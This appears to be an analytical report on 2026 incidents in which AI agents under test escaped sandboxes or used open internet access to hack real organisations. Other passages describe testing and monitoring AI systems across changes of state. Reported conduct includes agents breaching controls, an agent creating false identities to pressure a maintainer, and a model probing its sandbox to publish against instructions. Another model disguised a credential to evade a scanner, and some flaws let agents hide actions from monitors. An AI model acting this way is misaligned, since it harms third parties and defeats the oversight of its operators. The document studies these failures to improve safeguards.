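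OpenAI could remove non-public information from the independent investigators' report, though the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except in the places they marked. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyze it. They did not study whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

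### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. All six took place in an environment built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

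Three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four it eventually recognized that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026.
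- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before the review. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

A Meta model also hacked another company during testing. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites unnamed sources who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it changed the other company's internal systems. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed the model's internet access on a misconfiguration by Irregular. Willison also links to a report, which Google later confirmed, that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies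 in May during a test that Irregular ran.

The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases shouldn't count as three independent signs of how often such tests go wrong, because they share a contractor. One mistaken assumption about a network can affect every developer that uses the same environment. A single repair could also protect several of them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in which the sandbox was not breached. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models in simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like a real attacker's. It also had the developers' cyber filters switched off.

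Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, across nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These percentages are not reliable rates for either model, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused.

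Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is far lower than AISI's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across many kinds of test, while AISI also counted failed attempts, in a single evaluation that allowed internet access.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Forbidden, but agents broke through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
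| Filters against cyberattacks | Off | Off | Off |
| Faults in the setup | Impossible tasks and a server shared by many runs | An internet connection that nobody knew about | In some runs, a prompt that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed |
| Time to discovery | Nine days from the start of the breach | About three months from the earliest incident | Three days from the first action |
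| How staff found it | An alert about a later attack | A review of old runs | An alert about unusual traffic |

In all three cases, the filters were off, agents could reach the live internet, and the setup had a fault. None of the organizations had a monitor built to watch these tests as they ran. AISI's security staff spotted the traffic through general monitoring and stopped every run within an hour, so even monitoring not built for such tests can limit the damage.

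The incidents differ more in how excusable the models' behavior was. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with the case of OpenAI's agents, which got out on their own. An agent that uses an open connection after its operator has told it there is no internet may sincerely believe that a real company is part of the test. OpenAI's agents had to defeat a control to get out, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. AISI can't yet tell when its agents understood that their targets were real.

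### OpenAI's long-horizon model

Employees can also encounter new hazards when they use an unreleased model for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access and monitored their use. The model then did things that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

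In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to make a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up at that point.

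OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but that could not undo the method's publication. Other contestants had already seen the submission, and at least six later record entries cited it.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential to recover other systems' private solutions. The model disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognized it, and explained openly that it was doing so. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence was not. Those controls may have been adequate for a model that stopped when blocked, but the new model had hours to try alternatives, and OpenAI started using it before it had monitoring in place that followed a whole task.

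OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. A new monitor follows the entire sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity.

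This replay is useful evidence, but it is likely to overstate how well the safeguards work, because OpenAI designed them after seeing the same failures. One of the supposedly minor misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end. It did no damage because it timed out before running, so its low severity was partly due to luck.

OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day it linked its test agents to the Hugging Face breach. It had been improving its monitoring of internal use, but its test runs still lacked similar monitoring. OpenAI now estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

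### Would normal safeguards have prevented these incidents?

One objection is that the models misbehaved and the operating state only gave them the opportunity. OpenAI partly agrees. CyberScoop reports that the company concluded the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) as of security. One way to test the objection is to ask which incidents would probably have happened even with the normal safeguards on.

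OpenAI's public filters would have blocked the ExploitGym tasks, so the agents would never have started. The same is probably true of the hacking exercises at Anthropic and AISI. But little follows from this, because nobody could have run the tests with the filters on.

A fairer comparison uses the same task with the other protections restored. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the production software and system prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could cut this rate by more than 99 percent. OpenAI also found that its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs OpenAI checked.

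Both results come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and "could fall" may describe the best case. Even a hundredfold reduction would not guarantee safety at this scale, because seven of the 700 attackers would remain if it applied evenly. Seven agents might achieve far less than 700, since the attack depended on cooperation, but a single agent started the main message board, and most of the agents that found it during the attack joined in.

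Anthropic likewise states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, though it reports no test of this. The claim is plausible because the tasks were openly about hacking. The Meta and Google cases probably belong in the same group, if those models also ran without their usual filters.

AISI's case is less clear. Filters would probably have blocked the hacking exercise, but a cyberattack filter might not recognize a polite message from a false identity as part of an attack. Normal service also differs between customers, since Anthropic's selected partners use Mythos 5 without Fable's classifiers. AISI does say the configurations it tested are not commercially available.

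Two cases best support the objection. The long-horizon model got around controls that were switched on. On May 8, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from files it could not reach, and it tried to break into the package server to get them. That run also lacked production safeguards, but a filter that looks for hacking requests would not have flagged a request to fill in a spreadsheet.

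The attacks during cyber tests would probably not have happened in public deployment, at least not on the same scale, but some of the long-horizon model's behavior might have. The models' own behavior was still partly to blame for the test incidents. In Anthropic's tests, one model stopped after identifying its target as real and another continued, although both had the same protections.

A test setup can also become unsafe without anyone changing it, because the models tested in it become more capable. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Evaluators therefore need to recheck a sandbox whenever they put a new model in it, even if the previous model never tried to leave.

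## Why ordinary evaluation misses these hazards

Several of the systems described so far did well in tests before they caused harm. OpenAI's sycophantic update scored well on fixed sets of prompts, and Summer Yue's email agent worked for weeks on a small inbox. Such tests usually measure one version of a model in one setting, which no longer applies once the system changes operating state.

### Too many combinations to test

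Suppose the furniture maker's chatbot has six components, each of which can be in three states.

| Component | Normal state | Two other states |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Main model | Fallback model, unavailable |
| System prompt | Current | Earlier version, temporary fix |
| Safety filter | Working | Failed open, failed closed |
| Memory | Current | Out of date, missing |
| Tools | All available | Some available, none available |
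| Human reviewer | Available | Overloaded, absent |

The chatbot then has 3⁶ = 729 possible configurations. From each one, any of the six components can move to either of its two other states, so there are 729 × 6 × 2 = 8,748 transitions that change a single component. Testing each transition once, at ten minutes per test, would take about 61 days without a break.

Components often change together, as when one server crash disables both the filter and the memory. Allowing for every combination of changes gives 729 × 728 = 530,712 transitions between configurations. Timing adds more cases. If an agent's task has 20 steps and a pause can come after any of them, the 8,748 single-component transitions become 174,960 cases. A language model may also act differently each time, so each case needs more than one run.

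A developer can safely skip most of these tests. For example, the model is unavailable in a third of the configurations, and most of those are probably harmless. But the developer has to know which tests to keep, and some dangerous configurations look harmless, such as the rollback that put the chatbot's old model behind its new filter.

### Too little experience of rare states

If a fallback model runs 0.1 percent of the time, it gets 10 hours of use in 10,000 hours (about 14 months) of service. An operator who sees no failures in that time may conclude that both the main model and the fallback are reliable.

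The *rule of three* gives a limit on what a record without failures can support. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n. The same rule works for hours of operation.

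The main model ran for 9,990 hours without a failure, which gives an upper limit on its failure rate of one per 3,330 hours. The fallback ran for only 10 hours, so its limit is one failure every 3 hours and 20 minutes. A fallback that failed that often would still have a one in 20 chance of getting through the 14 months without a failure. At this rate of use, it would take more than 1,100 years of service to learn as much about the fallback as about the main model.

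The record is even weaker evidence about the switch to the fallback. If the 10 hours came from 30 outages of 20 minutes each, the system has switched only 30 times, and as many as one switch in 10 could still go wrong. If all the outages happened at night, when traffic was low, they are weak evidence of how a switch at noon would go.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts, have the same limitation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model answers 520 harmful prompts, the number in the common benchmark AdvBench, and gives no harmful replies. A model that gave harmful replies 1 percent of the time would do this only about once in 200 attempts, so the result is good evidence against a rate that high. But it hardly distinguishes a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. Someone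 who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a probability of about 44 percent.

Outsiders often can't do this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. It points out that "0 percent" without the number of trials can't support any limit on the failure rate. It could mean no failures in 10 trials, which is consistent with a failure rate of about 26 percent, or no failures in 10,000. With rounding, it could even mean 4 failures in 1,000. The OpenAI result in the audit came from repeated attempts at a single task, which is weak evidence about other tasks.

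Even with better statistics, evaluators need to test the system in the state where the hazard appears. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop testing, based on an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a kind of failure not yet seen. Testing can stop once that limit is low enough, but the limit holds only for inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs, so tests drawn from normal operation don't cover an outage.

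A developer can gain experience faster by starting many tests from a prepared checkpoint. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cautions that the results may not carry over if the prepared states differ from those an agent reaches in service, or if the attempts share a hidden cause. For example, a checkpoint saved a minute ago lacks the 64 hours of outside changes that spoiled the plywood order.

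A test aimed at a specific weakness needs far fewer runs, but someone has to think of the weakness first. Kaur gives the example of a test that provokes harm from an unsafe system 90 percent of the time and from an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. Passing it once is as informative as seeing no harm in about 4,400 ordinary prompts when the harm rate in question is 1 in 1,000. Kaur works at a security company's research lab, which may favor such testing, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

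### Hazards that lie between components

Testing parts separately works only if they behave the same way alone as they do together. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents in which this assumption failed.

The Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software requirements didn't mention those signals, perhaps because the landing software would not normally have been running yet. But engineers had decided to start it early to spread out the processor's work. The software mistook the signals for a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface, and the spacecraft was lost.

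A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device would have passed a test in a parking lot. But on a ferry, parked cars move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards before an accident. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. The analyst then asks when each command in the diagram would be unsafe, and finally works out how each unsafe command could come about.

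Leveson and Thomas say a command can be unsafe in only four ways. The table applies these to the command "pause the agent", using the furniture maker's agents as examples.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The manager lets the agent keep changing prices after noticing that the percentage is wrong |
| Someone gives it when it causes harm | An engineer pauses the buying agent while the workshop is out of plywood and nobody else is placing orders |
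| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An engineer pauses the agent after it has sent a payment but before it has recorded it |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The pause ends while the finance system is still down, or lasts until the supplier's quote has expired |

The last row applies only to commands that have a duration. For example, Leveson and Thomas mark it "not applicable" for a flight crew's command to power off a brake controller, and they treat a controller that stays off too long as a problem with the power-on command. Similarly, if an agent has separate "pause" and "resume" commands, a pause that is too short or too long means the "resume" command came too early or too late.

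Each entry has to specify the circumstances that make the command unsafe, so that a programmer can act on it. For example, the entry "An engineer pauses the agent after it has sent a payment but before it has recorded the payment" leads to a requirement that the harness delay the pause until the record is complete. The analyst then asks why an engineer would pause the agent at that moment. The screen might show the agent as idle while it waits for the bank. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem, because the model does nothing wrong.

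In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA on coding agents inside a generic AI company. They and a language model produced about 250 ways things could go wrong with commands such as killing a running agent, which they grouped into 35 types. Some match the price-changing agent's problems, such as programs that outlive the agent, half-finished operations and locks that nobody releases. Others involve people. For example, if staff kill a healthy agent by mistake, their colleagues may be less willing to act on the next warning.

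Carlucci and colleagues found a hazard in model upgrades using another method, which examines how ordinary variation in the work of people and software can add up. A new model can arrive overnight while the monitors are still set up for the old one. The researchers conclude that evaluating the model alone would not have revealed the problems they found. They didn't run such evaluations for comparison, but the conclusion is plausible because the problems lie in the organization around the model.

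STPA considers the worst case and doesn't estimate how likely a hazard is, so a developer with 250 scenarios still has to decide which to address. It also has less of a track record with AI than with aircraft. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) agree in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that a system containing AI can be dangerous even when every component behaves as intended, but their analysis covers only a simple control system during its operating phase and leaves systems with several agents to later work.

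### When nobody is in charge of the change

In the plywood example, the engineer was responsible for maintaining the finance system, the finance department for the approval limit and the foreman for the workshop's stock. They all did their jobs, but none of them was responsible for checking on Monday whether the saved order still made sense, so nobody would have thought to test it either.

Carlucci and colleagues looked for gaps like this in what AI companies publish. They combined safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with current laws to describe how a generic developer controls its internal agents. They listed 21 control actions and tried to identify who had the authority to carry out each.

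The documents covered monitoring, sandboxes and code review in detail, but contained less about who makes decisions. Four of the actions had no named decision-maker. One was pausing a model, restricting it, or rerouting its work to a weaker trusted model or to people when confidence in the main model drops. The documents also didn't identify what information would prompt that decision.

The researchers also found an asymmetry. A senior safety officer could expand deployment by approving temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but the documents named nobody with matching authority to reduce it. The researchers' own list also lets that officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment as part of decisions about scaling, which makes the finding less clear-cut. Still, a general power to set limits is different from a duty to withdraw a misbehaving model at any hour.

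The study used only public material, so companies may well have people in these roles without disclosing it. Its generic developer may not match any real company, and the researchers acknowledge that other analysts could draw the system differently and find different gaps. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't check who would order a pause, but only weak evidence that nobody would. Such a gap can exist, as it did at Knight Capital, where the SEC found that staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect the faulty router.

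### Unforeseen or neglected?

One objection is that engineers already knew about many of these hazards and left them in place. If so, better methods for finding hazards would not help much.

The documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents, supports this objection. *Rewind sessions for agents* describes a feature that returns an agent's session to an earlier point. It warns that the feature "does not manage external dependencies" and makes developers responsible for restoring any outside systems their agents have changed. It also says that the model "effectively forgets" the requests the user has rewound, although they stay in the log. A developer who reads the page learns that a rewind won't reverse a payment the agent has made, and that the agent won't remember making it.

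IQAI, which makes an agent kit separate from Google's, also warns that rewinding can't undo database writes or sent emails. Zheng and colleagues trace the difficulty to the *output commit problem*, which computer scientists were already studying in the 1980s. Yet none of the 12 frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that an agent's action would happen exactly once.

The warning doesn't prove that Google foresaw the hazard, however. Google released the rewind feature on October 22, 2025, according to 大橋, in *[ADK] What's new in 1.17.0*, and the warning was online by March 2026, when Zheng and colleagues consulted it. Google may have published it with the feature or added it after users had problems. The warning also alerts developers only that a payment will remain, not that the model may write the repeated request differently and so get past the bank's check for duplicates.

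These hazards may also be neglected partly because they are hard to fix. According to Zheng and colleagues, a LangGraph maintainer confirmed that finished steps can run again when an agent resumes, but said the problem was difficult to fix within the framework's design.

The Hugging Face breach was partly unforeseen and partly neglected. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws, but OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier. Such judgments can easily be unfair to developers, because after an accident someone can usually find a document that mentioned the danger, while nobody counts the warnings that weren't followed by an accident.

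The problem of external effects that survive a restore is better described as neglected. The general problem is decades old, and at least two makers of agent frameworks have documented it. But they leave developers to handle it, and developers may never read the warnings and may assume that a button labeled "rewind" undoes everything. A safer framework would block rewinding past a payment until someone confirms what should happen to the payment.

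## Tests and monitoring for changes of state

Developers will not test all 8,748 ways one component of a simple chatbot can change, so they have to choose which to test. A practical approach is to start from the known hazards and give each one a test to run in advance and a signal to watch for in service.

| Hazard | Test | Warning signal in service |
|---|---|---|
| A stopped agent leaves programs running or data half-written | Interrupt it at every step, then look for surviving programs, locks and partial writes | Activity from a task marked as stopped |
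| A restored agent repeats or loses a payment | Crash it between the payment and the record | The bank's list differs from the agent's |
| A resumed agent acts on old facts or approvals | Change a price, limit or permission during the pause | The age of a plan or approval when the agent uses it |
| A summary drops an instruction | Give a rule, fill the context window, then offer a chance to break the rule | An action that breaks a rule stored outside the chat |
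| A rolled-back model does not fit current data and filters | Run the old and new versions together on current data | A configuration that nobody has tested |
| A fallback or compressed model refuses less often | Repeat the safety evaluations on exactly what users get | Refusal rates, separated by state |
| A filter fails open | Break the filter on purpose | A missed heartbeat, or a harmful test request that gets through |
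| The system flips between two controllers | Hold its input near the switching threshold | The number of switches per hour |
| Retries or diverted users overload a service | Cut off the main model under realistic load | Attempts per original request |
| Many machines ask for human help at once | Trigger hundreds of requests together | The wait for a human answer |
| Staff can no longer do the work alone | Have them work without the system | Results on cases done without AI |
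| A test run reaches the outside world | Have agents try to escape before the real test | Any unexpected outgoing connection |

Tests for crashes and old approvals are most urgent for an agent that spends money. For a chatbot built on a model with dangerous abilities, tests of the filter and the fallback should come first.

### Interrupting and crashing an agent

Suppose the furniture maker's buying agent takes 20 steps to order plywood. The developer first replaces the supplier, the bank and the mail server with stand-ins, small programs that accept requests and log each one where the agent can't change it. The agent then does the task once without interruption to give a correct result for comparison. On the next run, the developer pauses the agent after step 1, resumes it and compares the stand-ins' logs with the correct result. The developer repeats this with a pause after step 2, and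 so on.

Each step also needs a run in which the developer kills the agent's process without warning. If both kinds of run are repeated five times, 20 steps take 200 runs (20 × 2 × 5), or about 33 hours at ten minutes each. Replacing the live model with scripted steps, as Khan did in tests of agent frameworks, cuts this to minutes. Some runs still need the live model, because it may word a repeated request differently.

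Testing a crash between an action and its record needs more exact timing, which the stand-in bank can provide by killing the agent's process right after logging a payment. If the agent writes "about to pay" in its ledger before paying, there are three moments to test.

| When the crash comes | Bank's log | Agent's ledger | What the agent should do after restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sends the payment | Nothing | "About to pay" | Ask the bank, then pay |
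| After the bank accepts it, before the reply arrives | One payment | "About to pay" | Ask the bank, then record the payment |
| After the reply arrives, before the agent records it | One payment | "About to pay" | Ask the bank, then record the payment |

The agent's ledger looks the same in all three cases, so an agent that relies on it alone will get at least one of them wrong. The developer should also run a version in which the bank's reply gets lost and the agent keeps running.

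These tests need repeating after every software update. Khan ran the LangGraph tests on five releases, and the fault with changed answers appeared in all of them. Two other faults that users had reported first appeared in the 1.1 releases and were gone by 1.2.9. Khan also tampered with saved state in the five frameworks, and only AutoGen AgentChat clearly rejected it, so the tests should also include a damaged checkpoint.

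Restoring a long task from every possible point may take too much time. *Safe to Resume?* used logs of ordinary runs to identify which later steps depended on which earlier facts, listed the places where a restore might break that dependence, and then confirmed the failures with real restores. A developer could do the same for a task with thousands of steps, although this method finds only problems that leave a trace in the log.

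Research on conventional software suggests that testing changes of state finds many faults. Pillai and colleagues (2014) simulated crashes at many points in 11 programs that store data, including well-known databases, and found 60 weaknesses. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan and colleagues studied user-reported failures in five distributed systems. They traced 92 percent of the catastrophic failures to bad handling of errors that the software had already detected. They judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught 58 percent of the catastrophic failures, but they already knew what had gone wrong. A developer who doesn't know where to look would probably catch fewer.

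### Running old and new versions together

Before releasing an update, the developer can test whether rolling it back would work. The developer sends the old version copies of current requests, along with the memories, filters and prompts now in use. The old version uses simulated tools, and its answers are logged instead of being sent to users. For the furniture maker's chatbot, this would test model 1 with filter 2, the combination that leaks addresses.

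Each version also needs to be able to continue conversations the other started, because both serve users during a rollback. In one set of tests the new version writes the early turns and the old one continues, and in another they swap. The developer then tests whether the old version can read data saved by the new one. Copying 5 percent of requests to the old version adds roughly 5 percent to the computing bill during the test, and the copied conversations need the same privacy protection as the originals.

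### Testing every configuration that serves users

A chatbot with 729 possible configurations may run in only nine of them in a typical month. The developer should be able to identify those nine from the service's logs. The developer then runs the same set of harmful and harmless prompts on each, using the exact compressed file, system prompt and filter that users get. At 500 prompts per configuration, the test produces 4,500 answers, which most companies can easily afford.

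Logs don't show configurations that have never run, so someone has to add these by hand to the list of configurations to test. The list should include both the emergency fallback and the version that engineers would restore after a bad update. If a configuration that isn't on the list goes into service, the system can send an alert or refuse to run until someone has tested it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company evaluates both the model and its safeguards in research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A developer could apply the same rule to a switch from the main model to its fallback, but would have to do the review in advance because an outage leaves no time for one.

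### Breaking a filter on purpose

A filter can fail in several ways, and the software around it may handle each differently. In a copy of the service, the developer can:

- kill the filter's process
- delay its answers until the chatbot stops waiting
- make it return garbled answers
- make it approve everything
- flood it with requests.

During each fault, the developer sends a mix of harmful and ordinary requests and measures how many get through, how long staff wait for an alert, and whether the filter recovers by itself. A service that blocks requests when the filter crashes may still let them through when the filter is slow, if a programmer treated "no answer yet" as "no problem found". A filter that approves everything is the hardest fault to notice, because it responds promptly and reports no errors. If the model is dangerous, the developer should run these tests with a weaker model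 behind the filter.

### Having staff work without the system

A hospital can first test its radiologists without the AI, using old scans whose correct readings are known, which puts no patient at risk. If the radiologists do well, the hospital can switch off the AI for a quiet shift, with a second doctor checking the results and a rule for when to switch it back on. Someone should record everything that goes wrong, including missing passwords and phone numbers that no longer work.

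A short drill like this reveals problems with procedures but is unlikely to detect a moderate loss of skill. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in the Polish colonoscopy study, a hospital would need about 820 patients in each of two groups. It therefore has to spend months collecting results from work done without AI.

Drills can also test the people who decide whether to stop an AI system. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomes the "safety drills" in an early version of the company's rules, meant to test how well its culture would hold up in an emergency. A useful drill might involve sending a realistic alert at 3 a.m. and timing how long an authorized person takes to pause the run.

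### What drills have found and what they cost

*Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer and colleagues, 2016) describes a drill in which Google engineers blocked access to one test database out of a hundred to find out what depended on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company could not use important services that the engineers had not known were dependent on the database. The engineers tried to undo the change, but the rollback procedure, which they had never tested, failed. They restored access within about an hour using another method.

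The same book describes Chubby, an internal Google service so reliable that other teams built products that couldn't run without it. Google began deliberately shutting it down in any quarter when it had not failed on its own. Each shutdown exposes new dependencies while there are still few of them and engineers are at work.

Netflix practiced moving all its users out of one region of Amazon's cloud. When a database fault hit that cloud in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief dip in service and credited the practice. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show how bad the outage would have been without it. To be able to move users, the company also has to pay every day for spare servers that are idle most of the time. If three regions share the load equally and one fails, each of the other two has to carry 50 percent more than usual.

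The closest AI example is from September 2026, when OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training environment before it restarted training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings.

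One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February but had not released a new version, so the published version still contained it. OpenAI adds that it found no way to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which is a narrower claim than saying that no way remained.

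### Monitoring by operating state

Monitoring has to catch what the tests miss. The simplest tool is a record of every transition that lists its start and end times, its cause, the configurations before and after, any unfinished tasks, and who was notified. With such a record, the engineer could have seen on Monday morning that the plywood agent had a pending order approved on Friday. Ideally, nobody can edit the record later. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends write-once storage for agents' transcripts, which would also suit this record.

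A *configuration fingerprint* is a short code that changes whenever any part of the system changes. A program reads the version of each running part, such as the weights, prompt, filter and memory format, lists the versions in a fixed order and computes the code from the list. The system attaches the code to every answer. The program has to read the versions from the running parts because a deployment plan lists only what engineers intended to install. At Knight Capital, the eighth server would have had a different fingerprint from the other seven before the market opened.

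Customers who use a model over the internet can check for unannounced changes by logging the model name attached to each reply and running a fixed set of prompts every day, since they can't compute a fingerprint of the model's weights.

A *heartbeat* is a regular signal that a monitor, such as a filter, is still running. Without it, silence from a filter could mean that nothing is wrong or that the filter has crashed. If a filter sends a heartbeat every minute and an alarm goes off after three misses, staff learn of a crash in about three minutes. But a filter may keep sending heartbeats while approving everything, so it is safer to send it a known harmful request every minute and check that the filter blocks the request. The program that watches for heartbeats should run on separate servers from the filter, because one fault may otherwise stop both.

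A monitor can be working and still not receive everything. The Straits Times article reports that the research groups METR and Redwood found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A heartbeat would not reveal this, because it shows only that the monitor is running. Comparing the number of actions the tools carried out with the number the monitor examined might. If the tools carried out 10,000 actions and the monitor examined 9,600, someone needs to find the other 400.

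Comparing records in this way is called *reconciliation*, and it also works for external effects. A program can match the agent's ledger with the bank's list of payments every night. A payment that only the agent has recorded may not have gone through. A payment that appears only on the bank's list is more worrying, because the agent may make it again. Refunds and other corrections need matching too, and they may be common. *Safe to Resume?* cites a 2026 survey of companies in which 79 percent of respondents had reversed an agent's action.

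Error rates have to be calculated separately for each operating state, because an average can hide a very bad one. Suppose a system makes errors on 0.1 percent of requests in normal running and 20 percent in a reduced mode that it uses 0.1 percent of the time. If a million requests arrive evenly, the system makes 999 errors on the 999,000 requests it handles in normal running and 200 errors on the 1,000 it handles in reduced mode. The average error rate is about 0.12 percent, close to the rate for normal running.

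| State | Requests | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 999,000 | 0.1% | 999 |
| Reduced | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Both together | 1,000,000 | **0.12%** | 1,199 |

An alarm set to go off when the average error rate across all requests reaches 0.2 percent would not go off, even though one request in five goes wrong in the reduced mode. The average would reach 0.2 percent only if the reduced mode handled about five times as many requests as it does now.

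An operator who tracks error rates separately for each mode can spot a problem almost immediately. An alarm that goes off when two of the first 20 requests in the reduced mode fail has a 93 percent chance of catching a 20 percent error rate. At the normal rate of 0.1 percent, it would go off by mistake only about once in 5,000 switches. The operator must be able to recognize errors quickly, which is easy for a failed payment and much harder for bad medical advice. It also helps to track the first few minutes after each switch separately, because the new model takes over unfinished work then.

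### How quickly an alert leads to a pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one monitoring system in unusual detail. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

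A suspicious action may therefore continue for about an hour. A response within that time might be fast enough for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which unfolded over several days, but it would have been too slow for Knight Capital, whose losses built up in about 45 minutes. Carlucci and colleagues list the 30-minute delay among the points on which outsiders can't judge from public documents whether a control is adequate.

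The August rule also relied on somebody answering the alert. By late September, OpenAI was recommending that a training run pause automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. This fail-closed design suits a training run, which can usually restart from a checkpoint, better than an agent in the middle of a payment.

### The pauses of 2026 and the conditions for restarting

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in the summer of 2026, in some cases because of the incidents in its test runs. Several of these pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

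| What OpenAI paused | When | What it did or required before restarting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of its long-horizon model | Some weeks before July 20 | New evaluations, monitoring of whole tasks, replays of past failures | Limited access restored by July 20 |
| Model use in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | July, after the Hugging Face breach | A check of each workload against tighter security rules | Some work resumed, but much remained paused on August 18 |
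| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, over by August 18 | Stronger security and wider monitoring | Resumed |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on August 18 | Smaller runs to study behavior, checks of safeguards, more evidence of alignment | Started on August 28 |
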